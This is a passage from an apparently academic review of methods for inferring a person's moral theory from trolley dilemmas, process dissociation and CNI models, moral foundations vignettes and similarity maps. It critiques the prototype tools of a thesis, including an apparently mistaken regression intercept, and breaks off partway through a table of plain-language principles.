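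A scoring rule based on this table would still make many mistakes, because some of the verdicts are weakly supported. Rautenbach and Keet's utilitarian home calls the police because the public outnumbers the family. This reasoning counts the people who gain and lose but ignores how much they gain or lose. A utilitarian could easily think that an arrest would hurt the girl badly and that one report would add almost nothing to public safety. Rautenbach and Keet also conclude that under divine command theory the home should tell the police, because the only relevant commandment forbids lying, but the home could keep quiet without lying. A case can identify a theory only if most people who hold that theory would agree on the verdict.

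Cases about obeying a rule have a similar weakness. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, examined a widely cited set of questions for testing language models on ethics. The set's deontology questions test whether a model can follow rules, but people who hold other theories follow rules too. A rule utilitarian keeps promises because a general practice of promise-keeping does the most good. Because the theories differ in their reasons for a rule, a person's refusal to break a promise reveals little about which theory they hold. To learn more, someone has to ask whether the person would still be obliged to keep the promise if a general practice of breaking such promises did more good.

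### Rewriting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers argue that even a complete list of a person's verdicts might not show which moral theory they hold. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of Normative Theories*, and Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, describe how to turn a theory that seems to ignore consequences into one that ranks them, a procedure called "consequentializing".

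Suppose Ruth believes that she must not murder one person even to prevent five murders by others. We can rank outcomes from Ruth's point of view, placing any outcome in which she commits a murder below any in which other people commit five. The instruction "bring about the best outcome" then gives the same verdicts as her rule. If Ruth also thinks she must not murder one person today to stop herself from murdering five tomorrow, we must also rank one murder she commits now below five she commits later. With enough such adjustments, rankings can reproduce many duties and permissions.

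Brown (2011) objects in *Consequentialize This* that a label which fits every theory is uninformative, and he argues that a theory must meet stricter conditions to count as consequentialist. Its ranking must be the same for everybody, which excludes Ruth's personal ranking. The theory must also permit at least one option in every situation, because some option always ranks first or ties for first. A theory fails this condition if two of its absolute rules can conflict and make every available act wrong.

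If Brown is right, some patterns of verdicts rule out consequentialism, but a tool would need many cases to find them. If two theories agree on every possible case, choosing the wrong one matters less for a robot than for a philosopher, because the robot would behave the same way under both and only its explanation would differ. However, a real tool uses only a few cases, and theories that agree on those may disagree about the robot's next decision.

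### Why accepting a sacrifice need not be utilitarian

For years, psychologists commonly scored "push the man" as a utilitarian answer and "don't push" as a deontological one. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, gave participants a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. People who accepted more of the sacrifices scored higher on psychopathy, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and on a scale of how meaningless they found life. Under the usual scoring, people who cared less about others therefore tended to be rated as more utilitarian.

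In 2015, before their work on the Oxford scale, Kahane, Everett and colleagues published four studies that directly tested the link between accepting sacrifices and impartial concern. Participants judged sacrificial dilemmas and answered questions about business ethics, giving to charity, and how closely they identified with humanity as a whole. Some also judged greater-good dilemmas. People who accepted more sacrifices were more lenient about unethical business conduct, gave less to charity, and agreed more with rational egoism, the view that promoting one's own interest is the only rational thing to do. Participants' sacrificial verdicts were unrelated to whether they thought people should help distant strangers.

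These are averages across groups, so they don't show that any particular person who would push the man is selfish. But the link with egoism is a serious problem for an elicitation tool, because egoism is one of the labels it has to assign. If the tool counts every accepted sacrifice as evidence of utilitarianism, it will classify some egoists as people who want everyone's well-being to count equally.

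In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) identify two features of the standard dilemmas that make answers hard to interpret. One is that accepting the better outcome always means breaking the norm against harm. A person may therefore push the man off the footbridge because they care a lot about the five or because they care little about harming the one. The other is that the utilitarian answer is nearly always to act. Gawronski and Ng reverse this in a version where the man is already falling in front of the trolley and you could save him by grabbing his arm, but letting him fall would save the five. Someone who refuses both to push and to grab may just prefer not to get involved, rather than be following a norm about killing or rescue.

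### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed the first of these problems with process dissociation, which they adapted from memory research. It gives each person separate scores for utilitarian inclination (*U*) and deontological inclination (*D*), so one can rise without the other falling. The method has four steps.

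1. **Write each dilemma in two versions.** *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, which used ten such pairs, gives the example of townspeople hiding from soldiers while a baby is about to cry. In the *incongruent* version, the soldiers will murder the townspeople unless someone smothers the baby. Utilitarianism favours the harm and deontology forbids it. In the *congruent* version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so both theories reject the harm.
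2. **Count the rejections.** For each person, work out the share of congruent cases and the share of incongruent cases in which they reject the harm.
3. **Assume how answers come about.** With probability *U*, the person goes by the consequences. If not, then with probability *D* they go by the norm against harm. If neither applies, they accept the harm.
4. **Solve for the two scores.** In a congruent case, both considerations lead to rejection, and in an incongruent case only the norm does. This gives

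$$R_{\text{congruent}} = U + (1-U)D \qquad R_{\text{incongruent}} = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*, and *D* follows:

$$U = R_{\text{congruent}} - R_{\text{incongruent}} \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{incongruent}}}{1-U}$$

Suppose Carla rejects the harm in 90% of congruent cases and 50% of incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Dev rejects it in 60% of congruent cases and 20% of incongruent ones. His *U* is also 0.4, but his *D* is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

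The usual scoring makes Dev look much more utilitarian than Carla, because he accepts 80% of the sacrifices that save lives and she accepts 50%. But the size of the benefit affects them equally. Dev is just more willing to do harm, and he accepts it in 40% of the cases where it achieves little.

Conway's doctoral thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, reports that this explains Bartels and Pizarro's result. It includes a study, carried out with Bartels and Pizarro, in which people with antisocial traits had lower *D* scores but not higher *U* scores, the same pattern that Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues found in 2018. Conway and Gawronski also showed that giving participants a second mental task lowered only *U*, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised only *D*. This is good evidence that the method separates two tendencies that the usual scoring combines.

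The method is less useful for labelling one person. With ten dilemmas in each version, and assuming that Carla's answers are independent, the standard error of her *U* is about 0.18, so her true score could plausibly lie between about 0.04 and 0.76. Halving that error would take forty pairs of dilemmas. Chance errors also affect both scores. If Carla rejected one more incongruent sacrifice, her *U* would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 and her *D* would rise from 0.83 to 0.86. Part of any relation between the two scores can therefore come from how they are calculated.

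The scores do not distinguish all four theories either. A consistent utilitarian has a *U* of 1 and no *D*, because the formula divides zero by zero. A consistent Kantian and a consistent believer in divine commands both have a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 1. An egoist's scores depend on the personal stakes. An egoist hiding among the townspeople would smother the baby in both versions, to avoid death in one and hard labour in the other, and would score 0 on both *U* and *D*. If the threat were only to strangers, the same egoist might refuse both times for fear of prison and get the same scores as a Kantian.

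### The CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to account for a preference for doing nothing. Its CNI model has three parameters: *C* for sensitivity to consequences, *N* for sensitivity to moral norms and *I* for a general preference for inaction. *C* and *N* run from 0 to 1. An *I* above 0.5 means a person leans towards inaction, and one below 0.5 means they lean towards action.

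Each dilemma now needs four versions. In an example that Gawronski and Ng reprint, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can give her a medicine that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her because of an immune deficiency. A norm forbids this. In the other two, she will die unless you let her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Here a norm of care requires you to act. Within each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and causes stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

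In the model, a person decides by consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they decide by the norm with probability *N*, and if they use neither, they do nothing with probability *I*. The last column of the table shows how often someone with a *C* of 0.3, an *N* of 0.5 and an *I* of 0.6 would act.

| Version | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal medicine, deadly virus | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.44 |
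| Fatal medicine, stomach cramps | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.14 |
| Send her home, stomach cramps | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.79 |
| Send her home, deadly virus | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.49 |

A researcher calculates the parameters from the answers. The first two rows differ by *C*, as do the last two, so *C* is 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. The second and fourth rows differ by (1 − *C*)*N*, so *N* is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5. *I* can then be calculated from the second row. Real answers never fit this neatly, so a program looks for the three values that best fit all four rates.

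The scores for *C* and *N* are reliable, but those for *I* are less so. Gawronski and Ng report a study of American online workers who answered twice, a month apart. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*, but only at 0.41 for *I*. The drawback is that the standard sets are long, with 24 or 48 dilemmas, many of them about killing.

Measuring *I* separately matters most when a tool serves people from different backgrounds. In two studies that Gawronski and Ng review, Japanese participants had a stronger general preference for inaction than Americans, so a tool that scored every refusal to act as deontological would label too many Japanese users as Kantians. On average, women showed a stronger preference for inaction and greater sensitivity to norms than men.

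### Criticisms and a recent test

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin object that the model depends on what they call "perverse" answers, which go against both the consequences and the norm, such as killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps. The model calculates *I* by dividing the rate of perverse inaction in the third version by the combined rate of perverse answers in the second and third. In the example, that is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.6. If nobody gave perverse answers, the model could not calculate *I*.

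Baron and Goodwin think many of these answers come from people who interpret the case differently from the researchers. In the hospital example, sending the student home when the virus is deadly exposes others to a fatal disease, and many people would say a moral norm forbids that. If they keep her in quarantine because of that norm, the model counts their answer as favouring consequences. Baron and Goodwin add that traits such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous cases rather than how much they care about norms or consequences.

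At least one of the original dilemmas failed a check. According to *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, Gawronski and colleagues re-examined eight of their own studies to see whether changing the norm changed people's answers. It generally did for five of the six basic dilemmas, but it made no difference in any of the eight studies for the sixth, which concerned an abduction.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, rewrote many of the dilemmas and let participants skip a case if they could not decide. Participants skipped more often, and reported feeling more torn, when norms and consequences conflicted. The order of steps in the CNI model rules out feeling torn, because a person who goes by consequences is never influenced by the norm. A model with an added step for detecting and resolving such conflicts fitted the answers better. When participants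 could not skip, they were less confident in their choices. An elicitation tool should therefore offer "I can't decide" and not treat a forced choice as a commitment.

The same paper contains a promising alternative to inferring a theory from verdicts alone. In two sessions a week apart, 787 people judged the dilemmas and then read an argument between two fictional participants, one defending the utilitarian answers and the other the deontological ones. They said whether each criticism was convincing and whose work deserved payment. They also judged a dispute over whether helping strangers at one's own expense is a duty or merely permissible. A statistical analysis sorted them into four groups:

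| Group | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | Sided against sacrifice throughout |
| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | Sided with sacrifice throughout |
| Altruism | 13.7% | No strong leaning on sacrifice, but treated helping strangers as a duty |
| Double effect | 10.4% | Accepted a death as a side effect of saving others, but not as the means |

The double-effect group follows an old doctrine that permits some harms a person foresees but does not intend. Its members would probably throw the switch but refuse to push, and a tool with only "utilitarian" and "deontological" scores would place them in the middle. The groups still depend on the choices offered. No fictional participant argued from God's commands or from self-interest, so the analysis could not have found a group of either kind. The researchers also compared only solutions with two, three and four groups.

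Within the utilitarian group, people with more psychopathic traits or stronger moral egoism were less sensitive to consequences, which counts against the idea that selfishness drives these answers. But the group did not generally think that people must make sacrifices for distant strangers. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that its members have a real moral concern for reducing harm, but only in situations like those in the dilemmas.

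People also did not always follow the principles they endorsed. Whether a death was a means or a side effect influenced the verdicts of all four groups, including the utilitarians, whose theory gives the distinction no weight. Part of this influence may come from the wording, since the victim "will die" in one version and "will highly likely die" in the other.

### Cases that separate the four theories

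For Genet, a better approach is to start from the four theories and look for cases where they give different verdicts. Each pair of theories should disagree on at least one case, and preferably several, because people misread questions and change their minds. The six cases below are invented and untested. The verdicts follow Genet's records, with egoism in its long-run form.

| Case | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Divine command theory | Kantianism |
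|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have savings you will never need. An anonymous gift would do a stranger far more good than the money does you. Must you give it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| You can charge a customer twice. She is poorer than you, and nobody will ever notice. Is it all right? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alone at home, you curse God out loud and feel better for it. Is it all right? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
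| During a ban on watering gardens, you water yours a little at night. It makes no difference to the supply, and nobody finds out. Is it all right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small lie would end a quarrel at work, to everyone's benefit including yours. Nobody will find out. Is it all right? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Your father would love a phone call tonight. It would take a little of your evening and bring you nothing. Must you call? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

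Each of the first four cases separates one theory from the rest. The gift singles out utilitarianism, because only a utilitarian has to give whenever the money does more good elsewhere. The double charge singles out egoism, the curse divine command theory, and the garden Kantianism, since you could not want everybody to ignore the ban. The last two cases each divide the theories into pairs, and the pairs differ between the two cases.

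Any two columns differ in at least three rows, so if someone who holds one of the theories gives one answer that doesn't fit it, their answers are still closer to that theory than to any other. A tool could therefore allow one mismatch and assign the closest label, but it would then assign labels too easily. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, 28 differ from some theory's answers by at most one, so a person clicking at random would get a label 44% of the time.

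A more serious problem is that some mismatches are real disagreements with the theory rather than slips. Someone might refuse to cheat the customer, see no harm in the curse, the garden or the lie, choose to call their father, and feel no duty to give away their savings. Many people probably think this way. Their answers differ from the utilitarian column only on the gift, so the tolerant rule would label them utilitarians, although they reject the most demanding part of the theory. The tool should therefore assign a theory's label only if the person gives that theory's answer on the case that isolates it. This person would then correctly get no label. Each row would also need several versions, so that no label depends on a single question.

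The divine-command column is the weakest, because it relies on Genet's short list of commandments. Many Christians believe that God also commands charity and obedience to the law, and they would answer the first and fourth cases differently. A tool could ask believers which commands they accept and then adjust the predictions. The cases also cannot identify a rule utilitarian, who might refuse to water the garden for non-Kantian reasons.

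### Removing distractions from the cases

Even when the theories recommend different actions in a dilemma, a person's answer may not show which theory they hold, because they may be responding to another feature of the case. In a dilemma from *Effect of subclinical depression on moral judgment dilemmas*, a driver can swerve and hit an older woman to save a young mother and her child. Someone who swerves may be counting lives, but they may also value the young over the old or want to protect a family. Seakgwa's requirements rule out such features. The Moral Machine, an online survey of car-crash dilemmas, deliberately varied such features because its purpose was to measure how people weigh them.

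Dilemmas involving relatives need similar care. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer dropped an existing dilemma in which the victim had a personal relationship with the person deciding. The phone call above is an exception because it tests for the commandment about parents. Anyone who answers yes out of ordinary affection will still look slightly more like a utilitarian or a believer than they are, so a label should never be based on this case alone.

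People may find it easier to sacrifice a victim who is guilty, because they feel the victim deserves it, or one who would die anyway, because they feel nothing is lost. In the crying baby dilemma, the soldiers would presumably kill the baby anyway, along with everyone else. In the hard-labour version the baby would probably survive, so the two versions differ in the baby's fate as well as in the benefit to the townspeople. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer removed guilty and doomed victims from their dilemmas, along with selfish reasons for the sacrifice, and always set five lives against one.

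The plan in each case must also be believable. Many people doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, and someone who refuses to push for that reason may still be a utilitarian. In four experiments that Gawronski and Ng describe, British participants gave less weight to consequences when told that an outcome "might" happen than when told that it "will". A tool should state outcomes with the same degree of certainty in every case and, after each one, ask what the person thinks would actually happen. It should discard the answer if the person doesn't accept the facts of the case.

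The tool should ask for reasons only after the person has judged every case. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that participants who thought about their reasons before choosing became more sensitive to norms. Asking for an explanation after each case could therefore make people look more deontological as they go through the cases.

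## Indirect questions about values, similarity and principles

People who cannot name a moral theory can usually say how wrong an act seems, whether two situations are morally alike, and which of several principles suits a case. Any of these answers might indirectly reveal which theory they hold. Seakgwa built one prototype that asks people to rate everyday wrongs and another that asks them to choose principles. Seakgwa also considered using similarity judgements but decided against it.

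### Rating everyday wrongs

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgements draw on several separate concerns. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which is the sense that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody. The theory's standard questionnaire asks about these concerns in the abstract. In *Moral foundations vignettes*, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) instead wrote 132 short scenarios, each describing someone who violates one of the foundations.

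The scenarios need no philosophical vocabulary, and other researchers have made them easier to use. Marques, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)*, translated them into Portuguese and tested them on Brazilians. Crone, Rhee and Laham (2021), in *Developing brief versions of the Moral Foundations Vignettes*, chose shorter sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best selections found so far.

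Seakgwa rewrote some of the scenarios to include an imaginary technology. This follows a design method called value scenarios, which helps designers imagine how a new product might affect what people care about. In one, a social media site for pets has become popular, and you see a video of a man whipping his pony for breaking out of its pen. In another, on a site where users post dares, a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body. The thesis includes 26 scenarios, six for care and five for each of the other foundations. Users rate each one from 1 to 5, and the program averages the ratings for each foundation.

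The added technology can change what people are judging. In one fairness scenario, someone playing a football video game uses a built-in option to make their avatar fake a foul. Plenty of people who despise real footballers for diving would see nothing wrong with using a feature of a game. Seakgwa acknowledges that nobody had validated the rewritten scenarios, so the evidence that the originals are valid does not apply to them.

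### From five values to a predicted verdict

To get from the five averages to a theory, Seakgwa used a regression that Damien Crone and Simon Laham published in 2015. They had measured the values of 307 people and asked them to judge sacrificial dilemmas. A multiple linear regression finds the weights that best predict one score from several others. With Seakgwa's intercept, the constant at the start, the formula is

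$$D = 3.25 - 0.21C - 0.09F + 0.04L - 0.04A - 0.16S$$

*D* is the predicted approval of sacrifice, and the other letters stand for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Here is the calculation for two participants in Seakgwa's trial:

| | Weight | User 11: score | User 11: effect on *D* | User 13: score | User 13: effect on *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | 3.250 | | 3.250 |
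| Care | −0.21 | 2.66 | −0.559 | 4.83 | −1.014 |
| Fairness | −0.09 | 3.6 | −0.324 | 4.0 | −0.360 |
| Loyalty | +0.04 | 1.0 | +0.040 | 2.4 | +0.096 |
| Authority | −0.04 | 2.6 | −0.104 | 2.6 | −0.104 |
| Sanctity | −0.16 | 1.8 | −0.288 | 3.4 | −0.544 |
| ***D*** | | | **2.015** | | **1.324** |

The cut-off is 1.58, the average approval of sacrifice in Crone and Laham's sample (2.70) minus one standard deviation (1.12). The prototype labelled User 11 (about 2.02, above the cut-off) a utilitarian and User 13 (1.32, below it) a deontologist.

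### Errors in the formula and the rules

The intercept of 3.25 appears to be wrong. A regression of this kind always predicts the average outcome for a person with average scores, so the averages determine the intercept. With the averages that Seakgwa quotes from Crone and Laham, it should be

$$2.70 + 0.21(3.46) + 0.09(3.33) - 0.04(2.42) + 0.04(2.74) + 0.16(2.40) \approx 4.12$$

Using 3.25 as the intercept makes everyone's *D* about 0.87 too low. This probably explains why Seakgwa's original cut-off of 2.70 produced implausibly few utilitarians during testing. With this intercept, somebody who gave every scenario the same rating could reach 2.70 only if that rating was below 1.2, which means they found almost nothing wrong in any scenario. Seakgwa responded by lowering the cut-off to 1.58, which roughly cancels the error.

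The effect of the wrong intercept does not cancel completely. With an intercept of 4.12 and the original cut-off of 2.70, user 17 scores 2.52 and changes from utilitarian to deontologist. User 15 scores 2.71, only 0.01 above the cut-off, so that label depends on the second decimal place. (The numbering restarts for each prototype, so these are not the users 15 and 17 who answered the questionnaires.) The wrong intercept leaves correlations with other measures unchanged, as does the reverse-item error in the questionnaire prototype.

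The signs of the weights agree with Crone and Laham's summary of their results, in which care and sanctity lowered approval of sacrifice and loyalty raised it. But the intercept would need to be checked against their full results before the formula is reused. The weights also come from the abstract questionnaire, which people normally answer on a scale from 0 to 5, whereas Seakgwa applied them to scenario ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so a care score of 3 may not mean the same thing on both.

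User 22 has the highest *D*, 2.16, of the nine people who used this prototype, but the thesis lists this user as a deontologist. In the table, user 22 has a sanctity score of 0.0 and two other users have loyalty scores below 1, which are all impossible if the lowest rating is 1. If user 22's real sanctity score was above 3.65, *D* would fall below 1.58 and the label would be correct. The program may have used answers that later went missing from the table.

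Another error may have prevented the prototype from giving two of its four labels. It classifies people as divine command theorists if their loyalty, authority and sanctity scores are at least one standard deviation above average, and as egoists if their scores on all five values are at least one standard deviation below average. The rules also use *D*. For authority, the thesis gives both the average and the standard deviation as 2.74, which looks like a copying mistake. If the program uses these numbers, a divine command theorist needs an authority score of at least 5.48 and an egoist needs a score of 0 or lower, and neither is possible on a scale from 1 to 5. The prototype labelled all nine users as utilitarians or deontologists.

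### Why caring about harm lowers the utilitarian score

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the formula would still have a worse problem because it counts concern about harm as evidence against utilitarianism. Each extra point on care lowers *D* by 0.21. The three users with the highest care scores were all classified as deontologists.

A person who gives a 5 to every scenario about cruelty or unfairness, and a 1 to everything else because acts such as eating pizza off a corpse hurt nobody, answers much as a utilitarian might. Seakgwa's formula gives this person a *D* of 1.59, just above the lowered cut-off. With the corrected intercept and a cut-off of 2.70, the score is 2.46, which classifies the person as a deontologist. Someone who sees nothing wrong in any of the scenarios, including the whipping, scores 3.66, well above the cut-off.

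This is not a fault in the regression, which predicts only approval of sacrifice, and Kahane and colleagues argue that such approval is not the same as utilitarianism. The prediction is also weak. If the five values varied independently, *D* would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 1.12 for actual approval, so the formula would account for only about 6% of the variation in approval. The true share is probably a little higher, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on related ones.

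The rules for the other two theories have a similar weakness. Seakgwa based the divine command rule on the finding that people who trace morality to God also care more about loyalty, authority and sanctity. A patriotic atheist who respects teachers and is easily disgusted could meet all three conditions. The egoism rule applies to people who score low on every foundation, although, as Seakgwa points out, none of the foundations covers self-interest.

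The scenarios would be more useful as direct evidence on narrower points. If a person still thinks it is wrong to eat off a corpse after being told that nobody will ever know or suffer from it, they probably do not judge acts by well-being alone. Their answer would be evidence that they are not a utilitarian, and no regression would be needed.

### Mapping which cases are alike

Asking people whether two cases are morally alike avoids naming any value or principle. *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson, 2020) combines Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike with the theory of conceptual spaces, which represents a concept as a region on a map where similar things are close together. A child can recognise a penguin as a bird without knowing a definition of "bird", because it resembles crows more than typical fish. Verheyen and Peterson suggest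 that a moral principle might likewise cover the cases that most resemble its typical examples.

They tested this on 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University and kept the answers of 392 who had paid attention. The students read ten cases about technology, including the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and internet censorship in China. They rated the moral similarity of each possible pair from 1 to 7, which took 45 comparisons. They also chose which of five principles should apply to each case, or none of them. The principles were:

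- weighing costs against benefits
- taking precautions
- sustainability
- autonomy
- fairness

The researchers had picked two cases as typical examples of each principle. About half the students saw the principles first, and the others rated the similarities first.

Multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map. The researcher subtracts each pair's average similarity from 8 to get a dissimilarity, which is small for similar cases. A program then places the cases as points whose distances match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. If cases A and B have a dissimilarity of 2, and C has a dissimilarity of 5 to both, a narrow triangle on a flat sheet matches all three exactly. But four cases that are all 3 apart do not fit on a flat sheet. The best flat arrangement is a square with sides of about 2.56 and diagonals of about 3.62. In three dimensions they fit exactly, as the corners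 of a pyramid with four equal triangular faces.

The usual measure of misfit is called stress. If *δ* is the dissimilarity that the ratings require for a pair and *d* is the pair's distance on the map, then

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum(\delta - d)^2}{\sum d^2}}$$

The stress is 0.17 for the square and 0 for the pyramid. The program Verheyen and Peterson used can also stretch or shift the whole scale of dissimilarities to improve the fit. Their flat maps had a stress of 0.155 and 0.167 for the two groups of students, and their three-dimensional maps had 0.088 for both. Random numbers gave an average stress of 0.235 for flat maps and 0.140 for three-dimensional ones, so the students' ratings had some real structure.

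On the three-dimensional maps, the two cases for each principle were close together, even for students who had not yet seen the principles. On the flat maps, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. For every case, students most often chose the principle the researchers had in mind, with shares from 46% to 86%. These results support the idea that people notice moral similarities without having words for them.

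The philosophers Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst had objected that people may mean different things by "morally similar". One person might compare how catastrophic the outcomes are and another how fair they are, so averaging their ratings would make little sense. The stable averages answer part of this objection, but individuals differed a lot. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and only 9% of students matched all ten cases with the intended principles.

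These differences matter more than the averages, because a tool has to find out what one user thinks. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 37% and 50% of the three-dimensional maps failed at least one test for real structure. A map based on one person would be even less reliable, because a three-dimensional map of ten cases has 24 coordinates to estimate, even after ignoring its position and orientation, and one person provides only 45 ratings on a seven-point scale.

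A tool could instead start from the group's map and stretch it to fit each user. Verheyen and Peterson did this with individual differences scaling, which needs only one weight per dimension for each person. Each weight shows how much that dimension affects the person's similarity ratings. But these dimensions distinguish between cases about technology, and there is no reason to expect them to match Genet's four theories.

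### Why a map of cases is not a theory

Two people can give the same similarity ratings and disagree about every case they rated. Suppose Farah and Piet both think pushing a man off a footbridge to save five is almost the same as killing a patient for his organs to save five, but Farah thinks both acts are right and Piet thinks both are wrong. Their similarity ratings are identical, so no analysis of them could show that one is a utilitarian and the other is not. A tool would also have to ask for their verdicts, or for the principles they would apply.

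Verheyen and Peterson did ask about principles, but each of their principles applies to only some cases, while a moral theory is meant to apply to all of them. A utilitarian who considers the *Challenger* launch and Chinese censorship very different would still judge both by their effects on well-being. She might choose precaution for the launch and autonomy for the censorship because she thinks these rules of thumb lead to the best results in such cases.

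Seakgwa considered measuring how much of the map each principle covers and treating the largest region as the user's theory. On the kind of map that Verheyen and Peterson describe, each point belongs to the principle with the nearest typical case, so the regions at the edge have no outer boundary, and their size depends on where someone draws the map's border. It also depends on which cases the researcher picked, since more cases about censorship would change the area around autonomy.

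The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A set of *n* cases needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so adding two cases for a new theory to a set of ten requires 21 more.

### Repertory grids

A repertory grid also starts from comparisons, but people have to explain them. The psychologist George Kelly developed the method as part of his theory that people understand the world through their own sets of contrasts, which he called constructs. The interviewer chooses some items, asks how they are alike or different, and then has the person rate every item on each contrast they mentioned. Seakgwa reports that Pai, Lee and colleagues used such grids in 2011 in a system meant to learn how people reason about dilemmas and to reason in a similar way.

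People use their own words, which is the advantage of this method for finding out which moral theory they hold. In this invented example, Lindiwe compares five acts and mentions two contrasts, "somebody gets hurt" and "you couldn't have everyone doing it". She then rates each act from 1 to 5 on both contrasts and on how wrong it is.

| | Somebody gets hurt | You couldn't have everyone doing it | Wrong |
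|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a customer twice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Watering the garden during a ban | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lying to end a quarrel | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cursing God when alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumping a queue | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Her ratings of wrongness correlate at 0.63 with harm and at 0.95 with her question about everyone doing it. That question is close to one of Kant's tests, which she hasn't heard of. Five acts are too few to rely on, and a rule utilitarian might give the same ratings. Asking her why not everyone could do it might help to distinguish a Kantian from a rule utilitarian.

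Translating a person's contrasts into theories is difficult. Lindiwe's second contrast is easy to match to a theory, but somebody else might say "that's just not on" or "my mother would be ashamed". Seakgwa rejected the method because an expert has to help construct the grid, and Genet needs a tool that runs without an expert. That objection was reasonable at the time, but software that can interpret ordinary sentences reliably would remove much of it. Someone would still have to check the interpretations. People may also fail to mention a consideration that matters to them, perhaps because it seems too obvious, and the grid will then omit it.

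### Choosing a principle for each case

Seakgwa's third prototype borrowed Verheyen and Peterson's idea of choosing a principle for each case but dropped the similarity ratings. It presents six cases. In one, a trolley threatens five workers. In another, hackers are emptying Lisa's bank account while children drown in a pond, and she works out how many she can save before she is bankrupt. The other four involve a cult demanding that you renounce your God, a friend's affair, a neighbour held hostage, and a student who must choose between his estranged sister's birthday and revising for a test. After each case, the user picks one of four principles, which correspond to Genet's four theories.

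The program counts how often the user chose each principle, and the principle with the highest count determines the label. If principles tie, the program shows one case for each and asks the user which presents the most important moral decision. The principle the user applied to the case they pick gets another point. This continues until the program has shown all the relevant cases. If the tie remains, the program tells the user that it could not find a theory.

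Suppose Thabo chooses the utilitarian principle twice, the Kantian one twice, and each of the others once. If he picks a case to which he applied the utilitarian principle in both rounds of the tie-break, he is labelled a utilitarian. If he picks one utilitarian case and one Kantian case, the score is 3 to 3 and he gets no label. The importance of a case seems a poor reason to prefer one theory, though. Thabo may think the trolley case matters most because five lives are at stake, whichever principle he applied to it.

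The rule also assigns labels very easily. User 65 in the trial chose the Kantian principle three times, the utilitarian one twice and the egoist one once, and the rule labelled them a deontologist based on half of their answers. Someone who chose at random would receive a label about 81% of the time.

Counting how often a person chooses each principle conflicts with using cases that are typical of particular principles. Verheyen and Peterson deliberately chose two cases for each principle, and each principle received between 16% and 24% of all choices. A program that counted the choices of a student who matched every case to its intended principle would have found a five-way tie. Seakgwa's cases also hint at particular principles, most obviously the case about renouncing God. A user may choose "God wills it" there because the case is about religion, not because they think God's will settles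 what is right. Someone with a single theory should choose the same principle in the cult, trolley and birthday cases. A tool that used this pattern would need a much stricter rule, perhaps five of six choices for one principle.

The prototype has no questions about what anyone in the cases should do. Two users could both apply the utilitarian principle to the friend's affair and reach opposite conclusions: one would tell his wife, to spare her years of deception, and the other would keep quiet, to protect the couple's daughter. The omission does not matter for labelling a user's theory, but it prevents the prototype from detecting users who have misunderstood a principle.

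### Plainer principles

People are likely to misunderstand the options, because some of the wording still relies on the philosophical vocabulary that the tool was meant to avoid. In the Kantian option, an action is right if it is "universally willable" and respects "the rational autonomy of others". Anyone who can interpret this confidently could probably have chosen Kantianism by name. The utilitarian option is easier to read but inaccurate. Its right act is the one that increases overall happiness "at the smallest emotional cost", which sounds gentle and might attract people who would reject the theory's harsher demands.

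The table below shortens the everyday descriptions of the four theories into untested options that a user could choose from. The last column restates each principle as a reason in a particular case, where a friend wants you to tell her boss she is ill so that she can go to the beach, and you think you shouldn't.

| Theory | Plain principle | Reason not to lie for your friend |
|---|---|---|
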